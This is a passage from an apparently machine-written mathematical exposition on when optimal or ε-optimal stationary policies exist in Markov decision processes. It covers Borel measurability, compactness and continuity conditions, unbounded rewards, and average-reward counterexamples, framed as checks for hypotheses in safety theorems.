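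Selecting actions is also easy. Given a countable list of actions that comes arbitrarily close to every action, the policy that takes the first listed action within ε of the supremum is Borel measurable. The list always contains such an action because, for each state s, the actions within ε of the supremum form a nonempty open set. Shreve and Bertsekas prove a result of this kind for finitely many stages, and the contraction argument extends it to discounted problems because uniform limits of lower semicontinuous functions are lower semicontinuous. The action set need not be compact, though compactness matters when we want a policy that attains the supremum, which the next section covers.

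### When the allowed actions depend on the state

So far every action has been available in every state. In many models, the agent must choose from a set A(s) that varies with the state s. Let Γ be the set of pairs (s,a) with a in A(s). A deterministic stationary policy is then a function whose graph lies in Γ. Blackwell proved in 1968 that Γ can be a Borel set with at least one allowed action in every state and yet contain no graph of a Borel function.

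One construction uses two disjoint sets of states, C₀ and C₁, whose complements A₀ and A₁ are analytic, chosen so that no Borel set contains C₀ and misses C₁. Such pairs exist by a classical result in set theory. Each Aᵢ is the projection of some Borel set Bᵢ of pairs (s,y). An action consists of an index i, either 0 or 1, and a number y, and it is allowed in state s exactly when (s,y) lies in Bᵢ. Every state has an allowed action because C₀ and C₁ are disjoint, so each state lies in A₀ or A₁.

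On C₀, door 0 has no allowed action, so every policy must take door 1, while on C₁ every policy must take door 0. If a policy were Borel, the states where it takes door 1 would form a Borel set that contains C₀ and misses C₁, but no such set exists. Randomising doesn't help, because Blackwell and Ryll-Nardzewski showed that a randomised Borel policy would yield a deterministic Borel one.

In such a model the supremum over Borel policies runs over an empty set. A universally measurable policy always exists, by the selection theorem. Yu and Bertsekas also list conditions under which a Borel policy exists. If Γ is Borel, any one of these is enough:

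- A(s) is countable for every s, as with the legal moves in a board game.
- A(s) contains a nonempty open set of actions for every s.
- A(s) is a countable union of compact sets for every s. Every closed set in Euclidean space is of this form, so closed limits on a robot's torques qualify.
- A(s) is closed for every s, and for each open set G, the states where A(s) meets G form a Borel set.

Ordinary action constraints therefore cause no trouble, but a theorem stated for arbitrary Borel constraints and Borel policies may be vacuous.

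### Why policy iteration can fail

Policy iteration alternates between evaluating a stationary policy π and looking for a policy whose action maximises r(s,a) + γ ∫ V_π(s′) P(ds′ | s,a) in every state s. The selection theorem applies to the second step only if V_π is upper semianalytic, which is not guaranteed when π is universally measurable.

For example, let D be Luzin's set, let the agent have two actions that earn 0 and 1, and let the next state be uniform on [0,1] whichever action it takes. Consider the policy that takes the action earning 0 on D and the other action elsewhere. Since D has probability 1, this policy earns nothing after the first step, so its value is 0 on D and 1 outside D. The value is therefore positive exactly on the complement of D, which is not analytic.

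The improvement step still works with two actions, because the maximum of two measurable functions is measurable. With a continuum of actions, taking the supremum involves projecting complements of analytic sets, and the result may not be measurable. Yu and Bertsekas cite an example by Blackwell and colleagues in which T turns a universally measurable function into one that is not even Lebesgue measurable. Yu relates examples of this type to a set whose existence can be neither proved nor refuted from the standard axioms of mathematics, so it is impossible to prove from those axioms that the improvement step always works.

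Continuous rewards and dynamics do not remove the problem by themselves, because a Borel policy may jump from one action to another, and its value function may jump too. Additive Gaussian noise smooths out these jumps in expectation. If the mean of the next state depends continuously on the current state and action, so does the expected value of any bounded measurable function of the next state. If rewards are also continuous and the action set is compact, the improvement step works.

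Yu and Bertsekas offer a more general repair, a mixture of value iteration and policy iteration. Restated for rewards, the method keeps an estimate v(s) of the value function and an estimate q(s,a) of the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Each round picks a stationary policy π and a Borel set B on which π is Borel measurable. It then replaces q by

F(q)(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ ∫_{S∖B} v(s′) P(ds′ | s,a) + γ ∫_B ∫ max{ v(s′), q(s′,a′) } π(da′ | s′) P(ds′ | s,a).

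The formula describes a stopping problem. After the first action the agent follows π, but at each step it may stop and collect v(s′), and it must stop if it leaves B. The method applies F one or more times, or solves for its fixed point, then sets the new v(s) to the supremum of q(s,a) over actions. Only the Borel part of π enters the integrals, so v and q remain upper semianalytic. The selection theorem can then supply a near-maximising policy for the next round.

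The method converges in discounted problems whatever policies it uses. At the true values, the maximum in the formula equals the value of stopping, so F leaves the true q unchanged. By the same contraction argument as for T, each round then multiplies the larger of the maximum errors in v and q by at most γ. The method reduces to value iteration if B is empty, and its evaluation step is that of ordinary policy iteration if B is the whole space and stopping is never worthwhile.

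A safety proof that begins with an ε-optimal policy needs none of this. The difficulty arises in proofs that improve an arbitrary policy step by step, for instance to show that an agent not yet seeking power would gain by seeking it.

### Worst-case claims

Claims about adversaries alternate a supremum over the agent's choices with an infimum over the opponent's, so the same obstacle applies to them as to policy iteration.

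Yu's minimax theorem overcomes this obstacle for a class of games in which the opponent sees the whole history but the controller never sees the opponent's actions. The theorem also requires that, once the controller's policy is fixed, the opponent cannot affect which of the events observable to the controller have probability zero. Noise with a strictly positive density ensures this if the opponent's actions affect only the density, not the underlying measure. Under a mild measurability condition on the performance measure, the controller's worst-case value is then universally measurable, and the controller has a universally measurable ε-optimal policy.

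The proof relies on the axiom of analytic determinacy, which concerns games where two players take turns naming natural numbers forever and the resulting infinite sequence determines the winner. Under this axiom, one of the players has a winning strategy if the set of winning sequences is built from analytic sets by finitely many unions, intersections and complements. Together with the standard axioms, it implies that projections of complements of analytic sets are universally measurable.

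Replacing a policy with a Borel one works poorly in adversarial problems. With a single agent, we can make a policy Borel by changing it, possibly for the worse, on a set of states that it reaches with probability zero. But an opponent may be able to steer the process into those states. Yu's condition on probability-zero events rules this out, but general stochastic games need not satisfy it.

Many worst-case claims don't need the extra axiom. In Yu's class of games, the worst-case value of a fixed controller policy is universally measurable under the standard axioms, so a theorem certifying a given policy doesn't need the axiom. It is also unnecessary when the opponent has only countably many actions, because the infimum of countably many upper semianalytic functions is upper semianalytic. Most published results on games of this kind instead assume continuity and compactness, sometimes for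 only one player.

### Which framework to use

With finitely many actions, Borel functions and policies are enough, and policy iteration works even if the dynamics are discontinuous. With countably many actions, Borel functions and policies are still enough for ε-optimality.

With a compact action set, continuous rewards and weakly continuous dynamics, Borel policies are again enough. If a proof requires improving arbitrary policies, it also needs smoothing noise or the mixed method. For other single-agent problems with Borel rewards and dynamics, universally measurable policies are the safe default. If the theorem concerns only one distribution of starting states, we can then convert the resulting policy to a Borel one.

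The framework for a two-player claim depends first on whether the agent's policy is fixed or the opponent's actions are countable. If neither holds, continuity and compactness conditions may cover the game. If they don't, the theorem has to satisfy the conditions of a result like Yu's and should list analytic determinacy among its assumptions.

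## Checking that an optimal stationary policy exists under discounting

A value function can be well defined even if no policy attains it. The earlier example with one state and actions n = 1, 2, 3, … that pay 1 − 1/n has no optimal policy, although it has no measurability problem and its value function solves the Bellman equation. *On the Convergence of Optimal Actions for Markov Decision Processes* (2015) makes the same distinction for general Borel models, where the discounted Bellman equation holds but the existence of an optimal policy requires further conditions on the rewards and transition probabilities.

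If the value is undefined, we can enlarge the classes of functions and policies, as the universally measurable framework does. No enlargement helps when no policy attains the value, so we then have to add hypotheses or restate the theorem for ε-optimal policies.

For bounded rewards, the second and third of the five questions have the same answer. Feinberg, Kasyanov and Zadoianchuk (2012), in *Average-Cost Markov Decision Processes with Weakly Continuous Transition Probabilities*, recall that a stationary policy φ is optimal exactly when its action attains the supremum in the Bellman equation at every state. This condition is sufficient by the earlier argument for discounted problems, and necessary because if V_φ = V then V = T_φ V_φ = T_φ V.

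Suppose that some policy with memory is optimal. Its expected return after the first action is at most V at the next state, so it can achieve V(s) only if its first action attains the supremum with probability 1. Every state therefore has a maximising action, and the selection theorem combines these actions into one universally measurable stationary policy. Thus, if any policy is optimal, some deterministic stationary policy is optimal.

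### Blackwell's results by number of actions

The size of the action set already settles many cases. Furukawa (1968), in *A Markov Decision Process with Non-Stationary Transition Laws*, summarises what David Blackwell proved in 1965 for Borel spaces, Borel dynamics and bounded Borel rewards:

- With finitely many actions, an optimal stationary policy exists.
- With countably many actions, an ε-optimal stationary policy exists for every ε > 0.
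- With any Borel set of actions, a (p,ε)-optimal stationary policy exists for every ε > 0 and every distribution p of starting states, meaning one that is ε-optimal from p-almost every start.

All these policies are Borel measurable. In the finite case, the policy that takes the first maximising action in some fixed numbering is optimal. In the countable case, "ε-optimal" cannot be strengthened to "optimal", because with payoffs 1 − 1/n no action attains the supremum. In the uncountable case, Luzin's example shows that there may be no Borel policy that is ε-optimal from every starting state.

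Continuity isn't required when the action set is finite. For example, a discounted game with six buttons has an optimal stationary policy even if its states are images and its dynamics are discontinuous, provided that the reward is bounded and the image contains the whole state.

Furukawa's version also covers some infinite action sets. Two actions are equivalent in a state if they lead to the same rewards and the same distribution of next states. For example, a heater that receives a real number but responds only to its sign has essentially two actions. The action set is "essentially finite" if there are Borel policies f₁, f₂, … and a partition of the state space into Borel sets S₁, S₂, … such that, for s in Sₙ, every action is equivalent to one of f₁(s), …, fₙ(s). Each state then has finitely many non-equivalent actions, though their number may be unbounded across states. An optimal policy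 still exists under this condition.

Furukawa also lets the transition law change over time. An optimal policy may then have to depend on time, even with finitely many actions. If the law repeats every l steps, a policy that repeats every l steps is enough. Adding the position in the cycle to the state turns this into an ordinary MDP with a stationary policy. Similarly, if a task's difficulty rises on a schedule, the state has to include the current point in the schedule.

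### A test that uses the Bellman operator

With a continuum of genuinely different actions, we need another way to find a maximiser. Light places the assumptions on the Bellman operator T itself, which gives a test that we can reuse from one model to the next. Choose a class D of bounded measurable functions on the state space that contains the constants and is closed under uniform limits. Then check two things for every f in D:

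1. Tf belongs to D.
2. Some measurable policy attains the supremum in Tf at every state.

If both conditions hold, V is the Bellman equation's only solution in D, and a stationary policy that attains the supremum in TV is optimal. The proof applies the contraction argument for the discounted problem within D.

We need a maximiser only for f = V, but V is unknown at the outset, so it is usually easier to check the whole class. Checking the two conditions separately also shows which of the two faults is present. When D is the set of bounded Borel functions, Luzin's example fails the first condition, while the example with payoffs 1 − 1/n satisfies the first but fails the second. Near-maximisers still exist in the second example, so we can conclude that there is an ε-optimal policy, but not an optimal one.

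A well-chosen D also gives information about the value function V. Suppose the state is a real number measuring the agent's resources, and there are finitely many actions. Suppose also that, under each action, having more resources now raises the reward and shifts the distribution of next states upwards. T then maps bounded increasing functions to bounded increasing functions. This class is closed under uniform limits, so V is increasing. Light obtains monotonicity and concavity results this way.

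### Compact actions and upper semicontinuous rewards

Light applies the test to a case that goes back to Maitra (1968), in *Discounted dynamic programming on compact metric spaces*. The action set is compact, the reward is bounded and upper semicontinuous, and the transition kernel is weakly continuous.

A function f is upper semicontinuous if, whenever xₙ → x, the limit superior of f(xₙ) is at most f(x). The function may jump, but at the jump it must take the higher value. This allows a fixed fee for placing an order, since the reward is higher at an order of zero than at any small positive order. A fixed bonus for ordering violates the condition, and an optimal order may then not exist. For example, if an order of size a > 0 pays 1 − a and an order of zero pays 0, the supremum is 1 and no order attains it.

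Take D to be the bounded upper semicontinuous functions on the state space. This class contains the constants and is closed under uniform limits. We can check the rest one operation at a time:

- **Integration.** Every bounded upper semicontinuous f is the limit of a decreasing sequence of bounded continuous functions fₖ. Weak continuity makes each ∫ fₖ(s′) P(ds′ | s,a) continuous in (s,a). These integrals decrease to ∫ f(s′) P(ds′ | s,a), and a decreasing limit of continuous functions is upper semicontinuous.
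- **Discounting and adding the reward.** Both keep the function upper semicontinuous. Call the result Q(s,a).
- **Maximising.** An upper semicontinuous function attains its maximum on a compact set, so every state has a best action. To see that the maximum is upper semicontinuous in s, let sₙ → s and let aₙ be a best action at sₙ. Pass to a subsequence along which the maxima approach their limit superior and, by compactness, aₙ converges to some a. The limit of Q(sₙ,aₙ) is then at most Q(s,a), which is at most the maximum at s.
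- **Selecting.** A theorem of Dubins and Savage supplies a Borel measurable policy that picks a best action in every state.

So an optimal stationary policy exists, and it is Borel measurable. In the previous section, lower semicontinuous functions gave near-optimal Borel policies without compactness, but these functions may not attain their suprema. For an exact optimum, the reward has to be upper semicontinuous and the actions have to lie in a compact set. A continuous reward is both upper and lower semicontinuous, so we then only need to check compactness.

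If the allowed actions depend on the state, each set A(s) has to be compact, and the sets must not shrink suddenly in the limit. This means that if sₙ → s and aₙ is allowed at sₙ, some subsequence of the aₙ must converge to an action allowed at s. Suppose all actions in [0,1] are allowed for s > 0 but only 0 is allowed at s = 0, and the reward is a. The best immediate reward is 1 at every positive s and 0 at s = 0. If an agent choosing which s to move to loses reward in proportion to s, it does better the closer s is to 0, provided s stays positive, so no choice of s is best.

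Large enough penalties can replace the requirement that action sets be compact. Restated for rewards, the condition used by Feinberg and colleagues is that if sₙ converges to s and the rewards r(sₙ,aₙ) stay above some fixed number, then the actions aₙ have a limit point in A(s). Together with an upper semicontinuous reward that is bounded above and a weakly continuous kernel, this gives an optimal stationary policy. *Optimality Conditions for Inventory Control* (Feinberg, 2016) gives the example of a cost |s − a|, with states and actions on the whole real line. Near any state, only a bounded range of actions keeps this cost low. The payoffs 1 − 1/n fail the requirement because the reward stays high for arbitrarily large n.

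An optimal policy may not exist even if large actions are penalised in each state separately. Let s range over [0,1] and a over [0,∞), with r(s,a) = 1 − |a − 1/s| for s > 0 and r(0,a) = −a. Every state has a best action, namely 1/s for s > 0 and 0 at s = 0. The best action tends to infinity as s approaches 0, and the best reward drops from 1 to 0 at s = 0. An agent that first chooses s, for a reward of −s, and then faces r once can get a total discounted reward arbitrarily close to γ but cannot reach it.

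### Weak and setwise continuity

Weak continuity of the kernel requires integrals to converge only for bounded continuous functions. *Near Optimality of Quantized Policies in Stochastic Control Under Weak Continuity Conditions* (2014) also defines a stricter notion, setwise convergence. Distributions μₙ converge setwise to μ if ∫ f dμₙ → ∫ f dμ for every bounded measurable f, continuous or not. In particular, μₙ(B) → μ(B) for every measurable set B.

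If the next state is exactly s + a, the transition kernel is weakly continuous but not setwise continuous. A small change in a moves all the probability to a nearby point, so the expected value of a continuous function changes only slightly, but the probability of landing on one exact point can jump from 0 to 1. Adding Gaussian noise to the next state makes the kernel continuous in both senses.

Feinberg and colleagues describe the same contrast in inventory control, where the next stock level is the current stock plus the order minus random demand. The kernel is setwise continuous if demand has a density, and weakly continuous for any demand distribution, including demand in whole units. More generally, Feinberg recalls that the kernel is weakly continuous if the next state is F(s,a,ξ), where F is continuous and ξ is random noise with a fixed distribution. This is because, for each value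 of the noise, a small change in (s,a) changes the next state only slightly, so the average of a bounded continuous function also changes little.

Neither continuity assumption implies the other. The weak assumption requires the dynamics to be continuous jointly in state and action, while the setwise assumption requires continuity only in the action, with the state held fixed. Yu notes that under the setwise assumption, the reward too needs to be semicontinuous only in the action. Rewards and dynamics can therefore jump as the state crosses a threshold.

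Under setwise continuity in the action, Light's test can be applied with D as the set of all bounded Borel functions. For any f in D, Q(s,a) is Borel, and it is upper semicontinuous in a for each fixed s. Since the action set is fixed and compact, a best action exists in every state. The states where the maximum is at least c form the projection of { (s,a) : Q(s,a) ≥ c }. This Borel set has a compact slice above every state, so its projection is Borel by a classical theorem. The obstacle from Luzin's example therefore does not arise, and a Borel maximiser exists.

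For a countable state space with the usual discrete topology, the two assumptions coincide. Every function of the state is then continuous, and no state is the limit of other states, so only continuity in the action remains to check.

### How one discontinuity removes the optimum

Consider a machine with a throttle that the agent can set anywhere in [0,2]. Each step at setting a earns a reward of a. At any setting of 1 or more, the machine breaks at the end of the step and earns nothing afterwards. There are two states, "working" and "broken". The action set is compact and the reward is continuous in the action, but the probability of breaking jumps from 0 to 1 at a = 1, so the transition kernel is not weakly continuous.

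With γ = 0.9, a constant setting a < 1 yields a total discounted reward of 10a. A setting of 1 or more breaks the machine and yields at most 2 in total. Breaking it later is no better than keeping the setting just below 1. The value of a working machine is therefore 10, but no policy attains it. A constant setting of 0.99 yields 9.9, so it is 0.1-optimal.

If the machine instead breaks only at settings above 1, the kernel still jumps, but the setting a = 1 is safe and earns exactly 10. So continuity is sufficient but not necessary for an optimum. One exists here because Q takes the better value at the jump. If the simulator's code used "at least 1" instead of "more than 1", the problem would have no optimal policy, although the value function would still be 10. A safety theorem should not depend on such a detail, which is a good reason to prefer a version for ε-optimal policies.

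Adding noise can also restore the optimum. Suppose the machine breaks when the setting plus a Gaussian error with standard deviation 0.01 is at least 1. The breaking probability p(a) is now continuous, and a constant setting a is worth a / (1 − γ(1 − p(a))). The best setting is about 0.966, with a value of about 9.63. However, the noise changes the problem. The optimal agent now keeps a small margin from the limit, whereas near-optimal agents in the original problem could make that margin arbitrarily small.

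### When rewards are unbounded

Suppose there are countably many states and two actions in each. Then all functions are measurable, and the maximum over actions always exists. If rewards are bounded, an optimal stationary policy exists. *A Counterexample in Discounted Dynamic Programming* (Hordijk and Tijms, 1972) shows that without this bound there may be no optimal policy of any kind.

Their example, restated for rewards, has states i = 1, 2, 3, …. In state i the agent can move on to state i+1 and earn nothing, or stop and collect

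γ^(−i) · (1 − 1/i).

After stopping, it earns nothing more. An agent that starts in i and stops in state n has waited n − i steps, so its discounted reward is

γ^(n−i) · γ^(−n) · (1 − 1/n) = γ^(−i) · (1 − 1/n).

The growing payoff exactly cancels the discounting, so an agent that starts in state i and stops in state n earns a discounted reward of γ^(−i)(1 − 1/n). This increases with n, but never stopping earns 0. Memory and randomisation can't help, because the agent's path is fixed until it stops. A policy therefore amounts to a probability distribution over when to stop, if ever, and its expected reward is an average of numbers below γ^(−i). So V(i) = γ^(−i), and no policy attains it from any state.

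An earlier example by Cyrus Derman had no optimal deterministic stationary policy, but it did not settle this point. Hordijk and Tijms explain that a time-dependent randomised policy earned infinite expected reward in Derman's example and so was optimal. In their own example, all the values are finite.

The Bellman equation holds here too, but choosing the action that attains its maximum gives the worst possible policy. Moving on has value γ · γ^(−(i+1)) = γ^(−i), which is more than the reward for stopping, so "always move on" attains the maximum in every state. Because that policy never collects any reward, the earlier criterion, that a stationary policy is optimal exactly when it attains the Bellman maximum, fails without the bound on rewards.

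To see where the criterion breaks down, let φ attain the maximum in every state. Applying the Bellman equation n times gives

V(s) = (expected discounted reward of φ over n steps) + γⁿ · E[V(sₙ)],

where sₙ is the state that φ reaches after n steps. If V is bounded, the last term tends to 0 and V(s) = V_φ(s). In the counterexample, the last term is γⁿ · γ^(−(i+n)) = γ^(−i) for every n, so it never shrinks. The whole value always lies in the future.

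In this example, no stationary policy is even ε-optimal for any ε > 0, so restating a theorem for ε-optimal stationary policies doesn't get around the missing optimum as it normally would. If a deterministic stationary policy stops in infinitely many states, it falls short by γ^(−i)/i in each stopping state i, and this shortfall grows without limit. If it stops in only finitely many states, an agent that starts in a state i beyond the last of them never stops, and falls short by γ^(−i). Randomising doesn't help, because keeping the shortfall below ε requires the probability of stopping in state i to be at most i·ε·γ^i. These probabilities have a finite sum, so an agent that starts far enough out will probably never stop.

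A policy that depends on the time as well as the current state can be ε-optimal. The agent can work out its starting state i from the two, so it can wait for a state n that is at least as large as both i and γ^(−i)/ε. Stopping there falls short of V by γ^(−i)/n ≤ ε. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, an agent that starts in state 1 has to wait until state 12. A stationary policy can still come within a fixed percentage of V, because if it stops in every state from N onwards, it earns at least a fraction 1 − 1/N of V from every start. The answer to the third question therefore depends here on whether the theorem's shortfall is absolute or relative.

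### Conditions that replace the bound

Unbounded penalties cause fewer problems than unbounded bonuses. If rewards are bounded above, so is V, and the term γⁿ · E[V(sₙ)] cannot stay above 0 in the limit, so a stationary policy that attains the Bellman maximum is again optimal. The compactness condition of Feinberg and colleagues therefore allows unbounded penalties. Even without continuity or compactness, Yu's theorem for nonnegative costs, restated for rewards bounded above, gives an ε-optimal deterministic stationary policy for every ε > 0.

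Rewards that are unbounded above have to grow more slowly than discounting shrinks them. Let w ≥ 1 be a weight function with |r(s,a)| ≤ c·w(s), and suppose the expected weight of the next state is at most βw(s), with γβ < 1. Let the distance d between two functions f and g be the supremum of |f − g|/w. Their expected values at the next state differ by at most dβw(s), so Tf and Tg differ by at most γβ·d·w(s). T is therefore again a contraction, with factor γβ.

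Yu's condition, ∫ w(s′) P(ds′ | s,a) ≤ λw(s) + b with λ < 1, reduces to this one. Adding a constant K > 0 to w makes the expected growth factor β at most 1 + b/K, and γ(1 + b/K) < 1 when K is large enough. In the counterexample, the natural weight γ^(−i) grows by a factor of exactly 1/γ when the agent moves on, so γβ = 1 and the contraction is lost. If the payoff were c^i · (1 − 1/i) with γc < 1, its discounted value would tend to 0 as the wait grew, so some stopping state would be best.

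Harrison (1972), *Discrete Dynamic Programming with Unbounded Rewards*, assumes countable states and actions. Its main condition bounds the expected change in reward from one step to the next instead of the reward itself. Under these assumptions, an ε-optimal stationary policy exists for every ε > 0. A reward equal to the agent's wealth satisfies the bound if wealth changes by at most a fixed amount per step. The condition fails in the counterexample, where moving on earns 0 and stopping one step later earns an arbitrarily large amount. *On Dynamic Programming with Unbounded Rewards* obtains an optimal stationary policy on uncountable state spaces by bounding the reward, with a bound that may grow with the state, and a weighted moment of the next state.

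### Hypotheses to verify

For a discounted problem with Borel spaces, rewards and dynamics, these checks apply in order:

1. **Discounting and time.** γ is a constant below 1, and rewards and dynamics depend on time only through the state. Total and average reward need further conditions.
2. **Size of rewards.** Rewards are bounded, or a weight function controls their growth. If rewards are only bounded above, the penalty condition in item 4 can give an exact optimum. If none of these holds, a policy that attains the Bellman maximum may be worthless.
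3. **Number of actions.** With bounded rewards and finitely many actions, or an essentially finite set, an optimal stationary policy exists and no continuity check is necessary.
4. **Compactness.** For other action sets, each A(s) is compact and limits of allowed actions are allowed. Alternatively, penalties keep good actions within a compact set, uniformly over nearby states.
5. **Continuity.** The reward is upper semicontinuous and the kernel weakly continuous, both jointly in state and action. With bounded rewards and a fixed compact action set, upper semicontinuity and setwise continuity in the action alone are also enough.
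6. **Fallback.** If item 4 or 5 fails but rewards are bounded, ε-optimal stationary policies still exist. The safety theorem then needs a version for them, with a proof that never uses an exact maximiser.

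## Checking total and average reward, where stationary policies can fail

The results so far rely on discounting, which makes the Bellman operator a contraction and makes whatever happens late enough negligible. But many problems have no natural discount factor. The obvious criterion is the undiscounted total reward if a task ends after an unknown number of steps, and the average reward per step if a system runs indefinitely. Some deterministic stationary policy is still optimal under either criterion when there are finitely many states and actions, provided the totals are well defined, but with infinitely many states, stationary policies can fall short even if rewards are bounded and each state has only two actions.

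We define the average reward of a policy as the lower limit, as n grows, of its expected reward per step over the first n steps, because the ordinary limit may not exist. Suppose an agent receives reward 1 at step 1, 0 at steps 2 and 3, 1 at steps 4 to 7, 0 at steps 8 to 15, and so on in blocks that double in length. Its running average alternates between about 2/3 at the end of each block of 1s and 1/3 at the end of each block of 0s, so its average reward is 1/3.

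### The settling chain

The states are the positive integers. In state n the agent can continue, which earns 0 and leads to state n+1, or settle, which earns 1 − 1/n at every step from then on. Derman (1966) gives a cost version in *Denumerable State Markovian Decision Processes* and credits it to Ashok Maitra.

An agent that starts in state 1 and settles in state n has average reward 1 − 1/n, because the n − 1 steps without reward don't affect the long-run average. Policies can therefore come arbitrarily close to 1, but none reaches it. As in the stopping example by Hordijk and Tijms, memory and randomisation don't help, because every policy's average reward is a weighted average of numbers below 1. A theorem about average-optimal policies therefore applies to no policy here, but a version for ε-optimal policies does, because settling as soon as the state is N or higher comes within 1/N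 of the supremum from every start.

With discounting, an optimal policy exists. Settling in state n is worth (1 − 1/n)/(1−γ), and continuing once before settling is worth γ(1 − 1/(n+1))/(1−γ). Settling at once is better when

(n−1)/n > γn/(n+1), that is, 1 − 1/n² > γ, that is, n² > 1/(1−γ).

From state 1, the best place to settle is state 10 at γ = 0.99 (tied with 11) and state 100 at γ = 0.9999 (tied with 101). The value of state 1, multiplied by 1−γ to put it on a per-step scale, is 0.82 in the first case and 0.98 in the second, and it tends to 1, the best average reward, as γ tends to 1. But in any given state n, the optimal agent continues once γ exceeds 1 − 1/n², so the optimal policies converge to "always continue", which earns nothing.

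### Blackwell optimality

A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor above some threshold below 1. David Blackwell proved that every finite MDP has a deterministic stationary policy that is Blackwell optimal. Sennott notes in *Average Reward Optimization Theory for Denumerable State Spaces* that such a policy is also average-optimal.

The usual proof that a Blackwell-optimal policy exists relies on finiteness. For a fixed deterministic stationary policy, the values V_π(s) solve a finite system of linear equations, so each is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. Two such functions either coincide or cross finitely often. With finitely many policies and states, there is a last crossing below 1, after which the ranking of policies never changes. In the settling chain, the agent's preference between settling in n and in n+1 switches at γ = 1 − 1/n². These switching points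 accumulate at 1, so there is no last one and no Blackwell-optimal policy.

For bounded rewards, the lower limit of (1−γ)V_π(s) as γ → 1 is at least the average reward of π from s. In a finite MDP, the two are equal for stationary policies, so a stationary Blackwell optimal policy π* also maximizes average reward. The average reward of any other policy π is at most the lower limit of (1−γ)V_π(s), which is at most the limit of (1−γ)V_π*(s), which equals the average reward of π*. On an infinite state space, the equality can fail even for stationary policies.

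### The leaving chain

Now suppose the agent can choose again at every step. In state n it can stay and earn 1 − 1/n, or move to state n+1 and earn 0. *On the existence of optimal stationary policies for average Markov decision processes* (Xia, Guo and Cao, 2020) discusses this example, which comes from Martin Puterman's textbook.

A policy that stays n times in state n and then leaves has average reward 1. By the time it leaves state n, it has taken n(n+3)/2 steps and earned n(n−1)/2, so its running average is (n−1)/(n+3), or about 0.96 at n = 100. An unfinished visit to the next state adds at most n+2 steps, which is negligible compared with the roughly n²/2 steps already taken.

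No deterministic stationary policy achieves this. If it stays in state n once, it stays there forever and averages 1 − 1/n. If it never stays, it averages 0. A deterministic policy would need to count the agent's visits to each state, but a stationary policy's action depends only on the current state.

Randomisation can replace the counter. Let the agent stay in state n with probability 1 − 1/n. Its expected reward in state n falls short of 1 by

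(1/n)·1 + (1 − 1/n)·(1/n) < 2/n.

With probability 1, the process eventually leaves every state, so n grows without limit. The expected shortfall at step t therefore tends to 0, and the average reward is 1 from every starting state.

Occupancy measures explain why this works. The counting policy stays n times in state n and leaves once. These counts are finite even without discounting, so the earlier formula for the matching stationary policy is still defined, and it gives a probability of n/(n+1) for staying. Ross gives this randomised policy for a cost version of the chain in *Non-Discounted Denumerable Markovian Decision Models*. The formula fails when a process returns to the same states forever, because the counts are then infinite.

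A leaving chain can also arise from a machine with two hidden states. *Blackwell Optimality in Markov Decision Processes with Partial Observation*, by Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille, gives an example that can be restated this way. The agent starts with a broken machine and gets no feedback, not even its rewards. "Repair" earns 0 and fixes a broken machine with probability 1/2, while "work" earns 1 if the machine is fixed and 0 otherwise. After k repair attempts, the agent believes the machine is still broken with probability 2^(−k). Working leaves this belief unchanged and earns 1 − 2^(−k) in expectation, so working corresponds to staying and repairing corresponds to leaving.

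A deterministic policy that depends only on the belief therefore earns an average reward of less than 1. A policy that schedules infinitely many repairs, but ever more rarely, averages exactly 1, but no policy is Blackwell optimal. If a fixed schedule ever has the agent work and then repair, swapping those two steps improves it for γ near 1. If it doesn't, the agent either repairs forever or makes all its repairs first and then works forever. A schedule of the second kind can be improved for γ near 1 by adding one more initial repair. Randomising over schedules doesn't produce a Blackwell optimal policy either.

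### Where randomising also fails

Derman left open whether an optimal policy might have to depend on the history or the current time, even when stationary policies may randomise. Fisher and Ross (1968) showed in *An Example in Denumerable Decision Processes* that it sometimes must. Ross works through an example, restated here for rewards.

The agent loses 1 whenever it is in state 0 and earns nothing elsewhere, so it wants to visit state 0 as rarely as possible. From state 0, it moves to state 1 or back to 0 with probability 1/2 each. In state i ≥ 1 it has two options:

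- **Climb:** move to i+1 or back to 0, with probability 1/2 each.
- **Park:** move to a parking state i′ with probability 1 − 2^(−i), and otherwise back to 0. From i′ it falls back to 0 with probability 2^(−i) at each step and otherwise remains.

Suppose the agent always parks in state i. It reaches i with probability 2^(−i) in each cycle, and from there it takes 2^i steps on average to return to 0. With the shorter cycles included, the expected time between visits to 0 is 3 − 2^(1−i). This is 2 for i = 1 and 2.5 for i = 2, and approaches 3 as i grows, without reaching it. If the agent never parks, the expected time is 2.

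Even if a randomised stationary policy parks in different states in different cycles, its expected cycle length is a weighted average of numbers below 3, so it is also below 3. Its average reward is minus one divided by that length, which is below −1/3. A policy that uses a clock can reach −1/3 by parking in state 1 for a long period, then in state 2 for a much longer one, and so on. It has to switch slowly because the long cycles that make parking in state i worthwhile occur only about once in 2^i cycles. No policy does better than −1/3, because the expected length of the next cycle is below 3 whatever the history, so the expected number of visits to 0 in t steps is at least about t/3.

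Stationary policies still come arbitrarily close to the optimum in this example. Yu (2021) points out in *Average-Cost Optimality Results for Borel-Space Markov Decision Processes with Universally Measurable Policies* that this can fail too. For instance, suppose an agent operating a machine in state k can either prepare, which earns 0 and leads to state k+1, or launch. Launching also earns 0, and with probability 2^(−k) it destroys the machine forever. If the machine survives, it earns 1 for each of the next k steps and then returns to state 1. A round that starts in state 1 and launches successfully in state k therefore takes 2k steps and earns k.

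An agent that launches in state N+j in its j-th round destroys the machine with total probability at most 2^(−N), so its average reward is at least (1 − 2^(−N))/2. Under a stationary policy, every round has the same positive probability of being the last, either because the launch fails or because the agent prepares forever. The payments therefore stop with probability 1, so every stationary policy averages 0, while nonstationary policies can average almost 1/2. A safety theorem that covers only stationary policies would miss what a capable agent does here, which is to take ever smaller risks over time.

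### Total reward

With γ = 1 and no averaging, the total reward may be infinite or undefined. Feinberg's *Total Reward Criteria* describes two classical cases that avoid undefined sums. Blackwell studied positive problems, where r ≥ 0, and Ralph Strauch studied negative problems, where r ≤ 0.

Assume V is finite, and let φ be a stationary policy that attains the maximum in the undiscounted Bellman equation at every state. As in the discounted case with unbounded rewards, φ is optimal exactly when the expected value remaining after n steps, now E[V(sₙ)], tends to 0. A policy is called conserving if it attains the maximum and equalising if this remaining value tends to 0. Feinberg credits Dubins and Savage, and Hordijk, with showing that the two properties together characterise optimality.

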